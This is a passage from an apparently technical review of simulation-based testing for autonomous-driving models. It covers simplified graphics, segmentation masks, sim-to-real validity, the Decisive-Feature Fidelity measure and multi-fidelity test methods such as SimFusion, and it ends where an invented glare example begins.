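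A likely explanation is that a network trained on images of the target alone could locate whatever was on the table without learning to recognise the target's shape. Tests with equally simple scenes would have revealed almost none of this problem. Simplification can both create a shortcut and hide it, which weakens the case for probing a model only with the kind of simplified images it learned from.

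Simplified graphics can also contain misleading cues. If a renderer draws every pedestrian in the same shade of orange, a network can learn to brake for the colour orange. To find out whether it has, the tester would have to recolour the pedestrians or add an orange box.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) takes a different approach to faults that come from the simulator, counting a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of the simulators it uses. A model that brakes for long shadows would fail only in simulators that draw them, so this rule could discard a real fault. The paper requires the simulators to have equivalent capabilities, but this would exclude a simulator without shadows only if the tester realised that shadows mattered.

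### Driving from masks

Some driving systems simplify the car's camera images before using them to drive. A segmentation mask replaces each pixel with a label for what it shows, such as road or pedestrian, which removes texture and lighting. Müller and colleagues used only two labels, road and not road. Their perception network produced the mask from the camera image, and a second network used the mask to choose two points for the car to drive through.

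The driving network could not respond directly to the colour of a van, because the mask did not contain it. The tester could therefore rule out colour as a direct cause without running an experiment. But the perception network still received the full image. If it marked a long shadow as "not road", the car might steer around the shadow. The tester could then look at the mask and trace the fault to perception.

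Müller and colleagues trained the driving network in CARLA and tested it on a truck one-fifth the size of a real one. In 11 trials of 10 to 50 metres, the truck reached the end of the road 82% of the time, and 100% of the time when the training images included random alterations. The best model trained directly on colour images did so 27% of the time.

However, the training data also differed. The perception network had learned from the real photographs in Cityscapes, while the colour-image models had learned only from CARLA. This could explain much of the gap. The experiment supports using masks to train a driving network in simulation, but it does not test whether masks make the causes of the network's behaviour easier to identify.

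The two-class mask also left out lane markings, signs, traffic lights and other road users, as Müller and colleagues mention. Leaving out traffic lights prevented the driving network from using a red light as a shortcut, but also from stopping for one.

In *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*, Behl, Chitta and colleagues (2020) tested which classes a driving network needs by training networks in CARLA on perfect segmentation masks with different numbers of classes. Merging classes such as buildings, fences and vegetation cut the number from fourteen to six (road, lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians, green lights and red lights) and slightly improved driving. When they also merged lane markings into the road, the success rate fell from 67% to 29%.

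The result shows that lane markings were important for learning to drive. It does not show how much the six-class network relied on them, because Behl and colleagues trained a new network for each set of classes.

The fourteen-class network drove more cautiously and ran out of time more often. Behl and colleagues suggest that the extra detail made it harder for the network to find the features that matter in a new town. This would be consistent with the network relying spuriously on buildings or fences, which a tester could check by replacing building pixels with vegetation in otherwise identical masks.

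Masks also made training more consistent. Behl and colleagues trained each design five times with different random seeds. Networks that learned from colour images averaged 25.6% success, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points. Networks that used masks with rectangles for vehicles and pedestrians averaged 58.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.8.

At that spread, a developer comparing two designs would need only about a fifth as many training runs to detect a given difference. The smaller spread might also make a shortcut found in one trained network more likely to recur in the next, although networks with similar success rates can still rely on different cues. In dense traffic, the standard deviation fell much less, from 7.1 to 6.3.

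### From CARLA to a simpler simulator to a robot

*Sim-to-Sim-to-Real* (Buitenweg, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested whether a simple simulator could predict real driving. Buitenweg trained networks in CARLA to steer around a town at constant speed, then tested them in CARLA, in a simpler simulator called Gym-Duckietown, and on a small robot that drove around a model road. Each network's score was the percentage of laps it completed.

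| Input | Networks trained in CARLA | Average gap between CARLA and robot scores | Average gap between Gym-Duckietown and robot scores | Correlation between Gym-Duckietown and robot scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour images | 8 | 66 points | 11 points | 0.80 |
| Greyscale images | 8 | 76 points | 15 points | 0.41 |
| Masks | 4 | 48 points | 1.5 points | 0.89 |

The simpler simulator, Gym-Duckietown, was clearly the better predictor of performance on the robot, but probably not because its graphics were plain. The robot's track closely copied Gym-Duckietown's layout, so Gym-Duckietown had higher visual fidelity to that track than CARLA did, despite its plainer graphics. CARLA was also too easy a test. All the colour and mask networks scored 100% there, so their CARLA scores could not show which would do best on the robot.

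The correlations depend on very few results. Without the best colour network, the correlation for colour images falls from 0.80 to about 0.53. Three of the four mask networks had the same score on the robot. Each robot score came from only ten trials, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

This study comes close to probing a real-image model with simplified images, because the networks moved from detailed images to plainer ones with their weights fixed. But none of the driving networks had trained on real images, and Buitenweg measured how often they succeeded, not what they relied on. He observed that one network had trouble with right turns both in Gym-Duckietown and on the robot. A tester could mirror the track or change the lines at the bend to find out whether the two failures had the same cause.

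He also found that networks trained in CARLA and Gym-Duckietown had similar activations in their image-processing layers, even though they performed differently. Similar internal responses to plain and realistic images would therefore be weak evidence that a probe will give the same result with both.

### What research on human drivers adds

Researchers who study people in driving simulators distinguish two kinds of validity. A simulator has absolute validity if measurements taken in it match those from a real road, such as drivers' speed on a bend. It has relative validity if effects have the same direction or order in both settings, such as drivers slowing down more for a sharp bend than a gentle one.

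A plain simulator could be useful for probing driving models even if it has only relative validity, meaning that it preserves the relative sizes of effects but not their absolute sizes. Suppose that, in real images, lit brake lamps raise a model's brake command by 0.50 and a closing gap raises it by 0.20. If these effects are 0.30 and 0.12 in plain images, the tester would still correctly conclude that the lamps matter more. But a simulator can lose relative validity if it leaves out a cue. A shadow that raised the brake command by 0.30 on real roads would have no effect in a simulator without shadows.

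van Leeuwen, Gómez i Subils and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of visual fidelity on curve negotiation, gaze behaviour and simulator discomfort*, had 24 people drive the same simulated rural road with three levels of graphics. They expected simplified graphics to improve experimental control, among other benefits.

| Measure | White lines on black | Coloured road and horizon | Full textures and scenery |
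| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average speed (metres per second) | 17.9 | 18.2 | 18.8 |
| Average distance from lane centre (metres) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Time with the steering wheel nearly still | 26% | 25% | 17% |

Driving did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between the two plain versions on any measure. With full graphics, people drove faster, stayed closer to the centre of the lane and made more small steering corrections on straight roads. The researchers had expected people to drive faster with plain graphics, because they would see less motion to indicate their speed. In bends, steering and gaze were similar in all three versions.

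The full version added textures and roadside objects together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also had no real-road condition, so it can't measure absolute or relative validity. Van Leeuwen and colleagues recommend testing textures and objects separately in future work. They think plain graphics may be useful for studying bends when the aim is to compare drivers or groups, which requires only relative validity.

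The comparison with neural networks has limits. Before each session, an on-screen message told the participants they would be driving on a rural road and described how it would look. People can use that description to make sense of white lines on a black background, but a driving network trained on photographs doesn't receive one.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whether simplified graphics make causes easier to identify, researchers need to vary the graphics alone, but many comparisons vary other things too. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares matched scenarios in four set-ups: simulation, a real vehicle connected to a simulation, mixed reality and the real world. Mixed reality, which adds virtual obstacles to real sensor data, reproduced real failures best. But the set-ups differ in the vehicle as well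 as the images.

In the mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 109 studies examine the realism of scenarios and road users. Of these, 50 concern traffic and only 11 concern the road and its surroundings. Sorokin and colleagues treat agreement between simple and detailed simulators as something to measure before relying on it. For graphics, an experiment could work as follows:

1. Researchers train several driving models on real images and plant known shortcuts in some of them, for example by adding a particular billboard to training images in which the driver brakes. Other models of the same design get no planted shortcut.
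2. They build one set of scenes in a game engine and render each with full graphics, without shadows and reflections, without textures as well, and finally in flat colours. The shapes, traffic and camera positions stay the same.
3. At every level, they make the same changes in matched pairs, such as removing the billboard or altering a shadow. They do this once on a single street and once across many streets.
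4. They make the same changes in real scenes on a test track, to check whether the simulated effects have the right size and order.

The planted shortcuts should include some that remain visible in flat colours, such as the billboard's shape, and some that disappear, such as shadows. Using only one kind would bias the comparison, towards plain graphics if the researchers planted only billboards and towards realistic graphics if they planted only shadows.

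Testing whether an effect differs between two graphics levels takes more data than detecting the effect at one level. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.1 at both levels and the two sets of pairs are independent, detecting a difference of 0.05 between the effects takes about 63 pairs per level. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it takes about 565 per level. Using the same scenes at both levels could reduce these numbers. Researchers should also train each model design several times, so that the result does not depend on one set of weights.

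Simplification would pass the test if, with the same number of pairs, the plain versions revealed more of the planted shortcuts without more false alarms. It would also have to do better than full graphics on a single street, because otherwise the tester could get the same benefit by keeping the background fixed. If the plain versions missed a shortcut whose cue they still contained, a likely reason would be that the images were unfamiliar to the model. The researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with models trained on plain images. If plain graphics worked for those models but not for the ones trained on real images, they would be useful for studying how networks learn shortcuts but not for showing that a real car's model has none.

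## Whether simulated findings hold for real images and real roads

The proposed experiment ends on a test track because an effect found in simulation matters only if it also occurs with a real camera on a real road. Repeating every simulated test with a real car would cost too much, so researchers often check something easier, such as whether the simulated images look realistic. How useful such a check is depends on what the tester wants to conclude from the simulation.

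### False confidence and false alarms

Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways a simulator can mislead a tester. If the simulated world is easier than the real one, the system may pass a test it would fail on the road, which gives the tester false confidence. The system may also fail because of a flaw in the simulator, which is a false alarm.

Suppose a team runs the same 100 scenarios in simulation and on a track, with these invented results.

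| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails in simulation | 12 | 8 |
| Passes in simulation | 4 | 76 |

The simulation and the track gave the same verdict in 88 of the 100 scenarios, but a useless simulator in which the system always passed would have agreed with the track in 84. The simulation missed 4 of the 16 real failures (25%), and 8 of the 20 failures it predicted (40%) were false alarms.

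False alarms send engineers looking for faults the car doesn't have, while false confidence can leave a real fault in place. The team could reduce false confidence with a stricter rule, such as failing any simulated run where the car comes within a metre of a pedestrian, but this would cause more false alarms. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing the whole table and separating routine scenarios from those close to the pass mark. Near the pass mark, the verdict can change between runs of the same test, so some of the 12 disagreements might disappear if the team repeated the scenarios.

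Both errors can also occur in a probe. In the earlier example, a simulator without shadows gave false confidence about a model that brakes for long shadows. A reconstructed street could cause a false alarm if the model brakes for the blur that appears when the car leaves its recorded path.

### Three kinds of agreement

A simulated scene can match its real counterpart in three ways. The two images can look alike, the system under test can give the same output for both, or the system can rely on the same parts of both scenes.

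Similarity between simulated and real images is the easiest kind of similarity to measure, but it does not account for how the system under test responds to the differences. A network may ignore a badly drawn sky yet react strongly to a slight change in the road surface. Lambertenghi and Stocco's 2024 study of image translation, which makes simulated images look more like photographs, found that image-quality scores did not consistently track how perception models behaved.

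Comparing a model's outputs on paired real and simulated scenes takes the model into account, but the outputs can match for different reasons. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that steers 20 degrees to the left in both scenes, because of a pedestrian in the real one and a road sign in the simulated one. If a tester then deleted the simulated pedestrian, the model would still turn left, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it ignores pedestrians.

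A probe therefore needs the third kind of agreement, which is also the hardest to measure.

### How Decisive-Feature Fidelity works

*Quantifying Fidelity*, first released in December 2025, introduced a measure of this third kind called Decisive-Feature Fidelity (DFF). The same team refined it in a benchmark released in November 2026, which Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. The benchmark calculates DFF as follows:

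1. The system under test processes the real image, and the tester reduces its output to one number, such as the predicted steering value or the average probability that a pixel shows drivable road.
2. The tester sets a target 0.1 away from that number.
3. An optimiser looks for the smallest change to the image that moves the output towards the target. It makes 60 or 80 small adjustments to the pixels, then selects the version with the least change among those that achieved at least 80% of the desired shift.
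4. The size of the change at each pixel forms a map of the decisive evidence. Averaging this map over a 16 by 16 grid removes fine detail.
5. The tester repeats these steps for the simulated image and compares the two maps.

In step 3, the optimiser minimises

(output − target)² + w × average pixel change + a small penalty for speckled patterns

where w sets how strongly it avoids changing the image. The final score is the average squared difference between the maps:

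DFF = (1/256) Σ (Mᵣ − Mₛ)²

where Mᵣ and Mₛ are the values for the same grid cell in the real and simulated maps. Despite the word "fidelity", a lower score is better. With a grid of only four cells, a real map of 0.04, 0, 0.02 and 0 and a simulated map of 0, 0.04, 0.02 and 0 would give a DFF of 0.0008. The same total amount of change has moved from the first cell to the second.

The December version instead searched for the smallest set of pixels to replace with plausible content, and averaged the maps from several random starts. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

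DFF intervenes on the image, using an optimiser to change it and measuring the network's response. But it changes pixels, whereas the earlier matched pairs changed objects or lighting. Researchers use a similar search to create adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that cause a network to make errors. The map may therefore show where the network is easiest to disturb, which could differ from what it relies on in normal driving. Safaei and colleagues describe the maps as an approximation and do not claim that they reveal the network's full causal structure.

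A second measure, Concept-Decisive Feature Fidelity (C-DFF), breaks the difference down by what is in the scene, such as road, sky or building. A separate network labels each grid cell with one of these classes. The tester averages the map over the cells of each class and compares the averages for the two images. If the average for the road falls from 0.020 to 0.012 while the average for the sky rises from 0.001 to 0.006, the model's output has become less sensitive to the road and more sensitive to the sky. The measure depends on the network labelling both images correctly. Small objects are also a problem, because a traffic light may occupy only one or two cells.

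### What the 2026 benchmark found

The benchmark used 96 photographs from KITTI, a set of German street recordings, and their counterparts in Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated copy with the same camera path. Ten image generators each produced a version of every scene. Safaei and colleagues then tested three perception models with fixed weights, which predicted steering, marked drivable road and marked lane lines. This gave 2,880 cases (96 × 10 × 3).

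They ranked each case by how good the image looked and how well the outputs matched, and separately by its evidence scores, DFF and C-DFF. In 426 cases (14.8%), the image and output ranked well but the evidence ranked badly. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 389 cases (13.5%) would fall into this group. The excess of 37 is statistically significant but small. Good images and outputs were therefore a poor guide to the quality of the evidence, though they did not particularly tend to occur with bad evidence.

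The 426 cases also need careful interpretation because "good" and "bad" are relative, so some cases would rank lowest on evidence even if every pair matched closely. Output agreement for lane lines averaged 0.12 on a scale up to 1, and even the lane-line case that Safaei and colleagues chose to illustrate high agreement scored 0.20. The image score behind "looked good" measured similarity to the Virtual KITTI picture that the generator was trained to reproduce, not to the real photograph.

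Correlations provide better evidence. If matching outputs were a reliable sign of matching evidence, output agreement and DFF would have a rank correlation near −1, since a low DFF means a close match. Safaei and colleagues calculated this correlation for the main 96 scenes and for 60 pairs from two other Virtual KITTI sequences that the generators had not been trained on. They also checked how well DFF agreed with a second, gradient-based measure of evidence.

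| Perception model | Output agreement and DFF, main scenes | Output agreement and DFF, held-out scenes | DFF and the gradient measure, held-out scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | 0.22 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| Drivable road | −0.14 | −0.051 | 0.874 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.019 | 0.109 |

On the held-out scenes, output agreement was almost uncorrelated with DFF for all three models. In the main scenes, agreement in evidence tended to be slightly worse when steering outputs were closer.

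This result is weaker for the steering and lane-line models because their two measures of evidence hardly agreed, as the last column shows. A measure that captures the wrong thing would also be uncorrelated with output agreement, whatever the true relationship. The result is more convincing for drivable road, where the two measures agreed well. But the DFF scores for that model depended mostly on how much the image had to change, and less on where it changed. Image appearance was also somewhat informative for drivable road, since held-out images closer to their target had lower DFF scores, with a correlation of −0.405.

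### A test with a planted shortcut

To test whether DFF detects a real change in what a model relies on, which low correlations can't show, Safaei and colleagues planted a known shortcut. They added a small patch to the top left of each image and trained two copies of the steering network. For one copy, the patch's brightness encoded the correct steering value and the road was uninformative. For the other, the patch was uninformative, so the network had to keep using the road.

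They then tested both copies on 60 new images, setting the patch to encode the original network's own prediction. Both copies agreed equally well with the original, scoring 0.66, so comparing outputs could not show which one used the patch, but comparing their maps could. The copy that used the patch had 3.5 times as much of its map on the patch as expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the copy that used the road. The patch copy's DFF relative to the original network was 0.00049, and the road copy's was 0.00023.

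This test is the best evidence that the method works, but it covers only the steering model, and a similar test did not work for the other two models. The steering test also compares different networks on the same image, whereas the benchmark compares one network's response to two images. DFF and C-DFF showed no significant response in an earlier attempt to plant shortcuts, which used a simpler explanation method.

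The two scores give a rough scale for the benchmark. For the steering model, the average DFF between real and generated images ranged from 0.00024 to 0.00036, depending on the generator. The lowest value is about the same as the difference between two networks that both use the road. On average, real and generated images differed less than the original network and the copy that had switched to the patch, though individual pairs could differ much more.

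### Training generators to match the evidence

If DFF measures something useful, developers might train image generators to reduce it. *Quantifying Fidelity* tried this with a small network that adjusted the settings of an existing generator. The average DFF on held-out images fell by 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for drivable road and 0.008 for lane lines, and output agreement improved.

The November benchmark did not reproduce the improvement. Safaei and colleagues retrained the generators, three using DFF, three using C-DFF and three using output agreement, and compared them with a baseline trained only to reproduce its target images. None had significantly better evidence scores than the baseline. The three generators aimed at the steering model also produced poor images. Both the training method and the evaluation had changed since the December paper, so it is unclear why the results differ.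 With 96 scenes, the benchmark could have missed a small benefit.

Apart from these mixed results, the support for DFF comes from one family of data and from still images. The benchmark comes from a preprint under review, and it doesn't test whether a difference in evidence changes how a car drives. Calculating DFF takes about a second per image on one graphics card, so testers could use it to pick out scenes for closer inspection.

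DFF also needs a matching real image for each simulated one. A tester who simulates a child running into the road in low sun usually has no such photograph. Safaei and colleagues acknowledge in the December paper that DFF best suits simulations that copy a real scene. For deliberately altered scenes, they suggest checking whether the evidence stays stable as the tester makes controlled changes.

### Recreating simulated scenes with real objects

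Another approach is to find a failure in simulation, build the same scene physically and see whether the failure recurs. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) did this in *3DB* for ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. Their tool places 3D objects in rendered surroundings and varies their position, background, texture and lighting, one at a time or in combination.

Leclerc and colleagues noticed that the network recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. They suspected that it had learned to associate mugs with coffee, since the mugs in its training photographs usually contained some. To test this, they kept the viewpoint fixed and filled the simulated mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network's prediction was the same for all the liquids in only 20.7% of viewpoints, and it was most likely to be "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee.

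Changing one factor at a time would have missed some failures. For example, the network usually recognised an orange at double size, but failed when the enlarged orange appeared against one particular mountain background.

For the physical test, the team used a real room and a fairly accurate 3D model of it. For each object, they chose five simulated scenes that the network had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified, then recreated them with real objects, using a phone app to help match the position and angle. In 85% of cases, the network was right about both the rendering and the photograph or wrong about both. Because half of the chosen scenes were failures, this agreement would have been about 50% if the simulator had no predictive value.

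This is good evidence that a careful simulation can predict errors on real photographs, but weaker evidence of what causes them. The recreated scenes varied the objects' positions and angles, not the contents of the mug. To confirm that coffee affects the network's response to real photographs, the team would have had to photograph the same mug with different liquids. Matching results can also have different causes, as in the example of the pedestrian and the road sign.

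Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, even after the team adjusted the materials by hand to look more realistic. Cars have shiny surfaces too, so driving tests could have the same problem, though the experiment included no road scenes. ResNet-18 is also much simpler than current driving models.

### From simulation to a track or a small car

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a similar process for a full-size automated car. The tester writes the scenario in Scenic, a programming language that can specify a range of positions and speeds. A second tool, VerifAI, searches that range for cases that break a safety rule. The tester selects some of these cases, runs them on a track and compares the recorded movements of the real and simulated cars.

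Comparing how the simulated and real cars move gives more information than comparing only whether each car passed the test. If both cars stop in time but the real one starts braking a second later, the simulator has misrepresented something that could matter at a higher speed. The method assumes that a test case always produces the same simulated run, which is not true of every simulator.

A tester who repeats only the simulated failures on the track can find false alarms, but not scenarios that the car passes in simulation and fails on the track. With time for 20 track tests, the tester could repeat ten failures and ten passes, preferably including some passes that were close to failing.

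Small cars make it cheaper and safer to compare simulated driving with real driving. In *Mind the Gap!* (2023), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a small physical car with its virtual copy. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that failures found in simulation may carry over only partly to the physical vehicle. They also warn that success on a small car does not establish success on a full-size one.

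Later experiments added set-ups between pure simulation and reality, such as the mixed-reality tests described earlier. The tabletop test in LanEvil++ is more relevant to probing because it repeated the intervention itself with physical shadows and road patches. Kenny and colleagues did something similar by removing the traffic cone on a closed course.

A tester could do the same for any simulated effect that is safe to reproduce. If lit brake lamps raise a model's brake command by 0.50 in simulation, the tester can park a real car ahead, switch its lamps on and off, and record the model's output without letting the model control the vehicle. The real street doesn't have to match the simulated one exactly, because the tester compares lamps on with lamps off within each setting.

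### Which differences change a test verdict

Every simulator differs from reality in many ways, and most of the differences may be harmless. To find out whether one matters, a tester has to check whether it changes the system's behaviour and, if so, whether that change alters the verdict.

Suppose a simulated car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour stops half a metre short of a pedestrian. If the real camera delivers its images 0.05 seconds later than the simulated one, the real car travels another 0.7 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian. A small difference in timing can therefore change the outcome of a test, while redrawing every building in the street could change much of the image without affecting the car's behaviour.

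Few studies seem to examine the whole chain, based on a mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues. They searched peer-reviewed work published since 2018 and kept 235 of 4,195 publications. Of these, 179 try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and 222 report some form of measurement or validation. They sorted the measurements into four families.

| What the study measures | Number of studies |
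| --- | --- |
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or path | 96 |
| Vehicle motion and controls | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies use measurements from at least two families, nine use at least three, and three use all four. Even these studies may report image quality and collisions without checking whether one affects the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how many studies check this.

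The table suggests that at most 34 of the 235 studies (14%) could have found out whether a safety verdict changed, because that requires measuring a safety outcome. A test with a different pass mark, such as staying within the lane, might fall into another family. The mapping also leaves out preprints, which matter in such a fast-moving field.

Physical evidence is more common than readers might infer from these numbers. In 50 studies, the researchers compared their results with a physical experiment in which the scene, the sensing and the vehicle control were all real. But a comparison with a real car may not be relevant if a computer gives the driving software perfect information about its surroundings. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, permits this in its virtual testing procedure. That can be reasonable for testing braking, but the result doesn't show how the software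 would handle glare.

Only eight of the studies test an end-to-end model as a complete driving system, compared with 29 for modular systems. Such a model may expose only its trajectory, so the tester may have to introduce each suspected difference between simulation and reality, for example by adding 0.05 seconds of delay or removing reflections, and measure how often the verdict changes.

Such results apply to the system and simulator that the tester used. A retrained driving model may start to rely on reflections that the old version did not use, and a previously harmless difference could then change the verdict. Repeating every physical test after each update would be expensive. Lambertenghi and colleagues propose comparing a full repeat with a smaller, targeted set of tests, to measure how much track time the smaller set saves and how many changed verdicts it misses.

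## Using simple and realistic simulators together

Detailed simulation costs less than track time but can still be slow. In one set of tests by Sorokin and colleagues, each scenario took more than five minutes in a detailed simulator and 80 seconds in a simple one. A tester can run most scenarios in the simple simulator and use the detailed one only where the extra detail would change the verdict, but it is hard to know in advance which scenarios those are.

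### Predicting when two simulators will agree

SimFusion, the method that Sorokin and colleagues developed, learns to predict this from examples:

1. It runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and records whether the two verdicts agree. The team used 592 scenarios in total.
2. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability of agreement from a scenario's parameters, such as the pedestrian's speed and distance.
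3. An evolutionary search generates new scenarios. If the estimated probability of agreement is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the simple simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one.

The team tested Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, on emergency braking and a cut-in. They tested FrenetiX, a motion planner, on a highway lane change. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators, so nearly all of this agreement was on passes. The agreement rates are therefore little evidence that the two simulators reveal the same faults.

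The table gives the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed, over six searches with equal time limits.

| Scenario | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency braking | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Cut-in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Highway lane change | 6 | 16 | 44 |

Overall, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as detailed simulation alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. Extra speed can't fully explain this, because in the cut-in scenario SimFusion ran slightly fewer tests per search than detailed simulation alone (305 against 320) and still found more failures. Mixing the two simulators seems to have steered the search towards dangerous scenarios, but the paper doesn't establish how.

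For FrenetiX, most of SimFusion's gain over detailed simulation alone seems to come from using two simulators. Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier, because SimFusion found 22% more failures than a version that picked the simulator at random. But that figure implies that the random version found about 36 failures per search, more than twice as many as detailed simulation alone.

Several failures can also come from the same fault, so the number of failures does not show how many faults were found. In emergency braking, SimFusion found 94% of the known types of failure and detailed simulation found 60%, but the failures SimFusion found were more concentrated in a few types.

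The method also misses failures. In a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one for emergency braking and 16% for FrenetiX. A pass in the simple simulator is therefore weak evidence of safety, even when the classifier predicts agreement.

It is unclear whether the simple simulators missed failures more often than they produced spurious ones. According to the paper's text, they missed more, but the precision and recall figures in a footnote imply the opposite. The footnote also seems to swap the two systems' figures, because those listed for Autoware Mini produce FrenetiX's agreement rate.

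These results don't isolate the effect of graphics, because the simple simulators also simplified vehicle motion and perception. FrenetiX only plans motion, so the scene's appearance may not have affected it.

### Other ways to divide the work

SimFusion treats the detailed simulator as the reference. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* instead looks for failures that recur across simulators, without treating any of them as the reference. This takes more computation. On a 70-metre road with three bends, for example, a model stayed in its lane in one simulator but left it in two others. On average, 70% of the failures this method found were valid by its own standard, compared with 47% when the search used a single simulator.

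*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that chooses the scenario and the level of fidelity together. The team worked at Waymo with 44,911 recorded scenes, each with 32 simulated continuations. A full test used all 32, while a smaller one used five, or about 16% as much simulation. The method estimates how much each possible test would reduce the uncertainty about the failure rate, then divides that by the amount of simulation the test needs. The smaller test is therefore the better choice if it provides more than about 16% of the information of a full one.

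With a budget equal to 50 full tests, the method learned which scenes were likely to contain near-accidents. It then selected a sample of about 2,250 scenes, which contained 51% of all near-accidents. The sample contained 39% when the method learned only from full tests, and 5% when scenes were selected at random. Because the method uses importance sampling to weight its final sample, it can also estimate the failure rate, which SimFusion does not do. But "low fidelity" here means fewer repetitions, so the experiment provides no evidence about plain graphics.

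*Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) uses a similar Bayesian approach to search for inputs that make a system violate a safety requirement. It notes that the differences between simple and detailed simulators vary widely across applications.

### Using a simple failure as a demonstration

A failure in a simple simulator may not recur in a detailed one, but a slightly different version of it might. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) uses the first failure as a starting point to search for that version. The method trains an adversary, which controls, for example, a pedestrian's movements, to cause collisions through actions that are as likely as possible.

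The adversary first learns to cause a collision in the simple simulator. Training in the detailed simulator then begins ten steps before the end of that recorded failure, when the pedestrian is already close to the car. Each time the adversary causes a collision, the starting point moves back four steps, until the adversary can cause one from the beginning. If the starting point has to move back five times in a row without a collision, the method rejects the original failure as spurious. Rejecting a failure often takes little simulation, because the first runs are short.

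Koren and colleagues tested the method on four differences between simulators, counting the simulation steps needed to find a failure.

| What the simple simulator simplified | Simple steps | Detailed steps with transfer | Detailed steps without transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filter to smooth noisy tracking | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
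| No simulated lidar | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

Whether this saves time depends on how long a step takes in each simulator. In the third row, the method saved 26,200 detailed steps but used 112,000 simple ones, so it saves time only if a detailed step takes more than 4.3 times as long as a simple one. In the last row, the method saved more detailed steps than the number of simple steps it used. The paper gives only one step count for each method in each row, so it is unclear how much these savings vary between runs.

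Reusing the adversary's trained network in the detailed simulator further cut the number of steps run there, to as few as 2,750. But in other trials the reused network found no failures, while one trained from scratch did.

Koren and colleagues warn that some failures in a detailed simulator may have no close counterpart in a simple one, and that starting the search from failures found in the simple simulator could make these harder to find. For example, a simple simulator with no sun can't reproduce a failure caused by glare. The system under test was a rule-based driver that braked for pedestrians in the road. The final demonstration used Nvidia's DriveSim, which has detailed graphics, but the driver was still rule-based, so the study doesn't show whether failures caused by a scene's appearance would transfer.

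### Real images with nearby views rendered in advance

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) combines real and rendered images in the same test. The driving model receives a real recorded scene and plans the next four seconds. A simple top-down simulation carries out the plan, gives it a score s₁ and records where the car ends up.

The model then plans again from several rendered views of the same street. The team renders these views with Gaussian splatting before testing any model. They show the street from positions around where the human driver was four seconds later, up to two metres to either side. The second score, s₂, is a weighted average over these views, with the most weight on those close to the model's own end position. If a model drifts half a metre to the left, s₂ therefore depends mainly on how well it recovers from about there. The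 final score is s₁ × s₂.

For 83 planners, this score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single plan from the real scene. It needed an average of 13 plans per scene, while the closed-loop test needed 80. The closed-loop scores came from another simulator, nuPlan, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts performance on the road.

The 83 planners also received the true positions of other road users, so that comparison did not depend on the rendered images. In a separate test, the team ran a model trained on real images on both real scenes and rendered copies of them. On the copies, its score for mapping the road and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6, while its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. This is encouraging for measuring driving performance but less so for probing, because perception changed noticeably. In views from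 shifted positions, the planning score dropped to 44.2 with almost no further change in perception. The team attributes this drop mainly to the unfamiliar positions.

In its current form, pseudo-simulation is poorly suited to studying glare, because Cao and colleagues removed recordings with severe water droplets or lens flares before reconstructing the streets. This makes the reconstructions more reliable but leaves out the images a tester would need.

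### Choosing fidelity by purpose

Song and colleagues interviewed practitioners at nine companies, who choose a test environment according to the evidence they need. They use simulation for dangerous situations and large numbers of scenarios, hardware tests for faults and delays, and proving grounds for real sensors under controlled conditions. They don't always follow this order and may return to an earlier environment when the software or the scenarios change.

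Two of the practitioners said that lighting, shadows and other physical effects are costly or difficult to reproduce. One also pointed out that a model can behave differently after engineers compress it to run on a car's computer. Tests on the original model may therefore reveal a dependence that the version in the car lacks, or miss one it has. None of the practitioners reported an established method for deciding when a scenario is realistic enough. The sample is small, and seven of the nine were existing contacts of the researchers, so other companies may work differently.

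### A suspected glare failure in three stages

Suppose a test car brakes too late for a pedestrian on an autumn afternoon, and its developers suspect glare. The log is also consistent with the pedestrian stepping out too close to the car, the planner reacting slowly, or a long shadow making the pedestrian hard to detect. The following results are invented.

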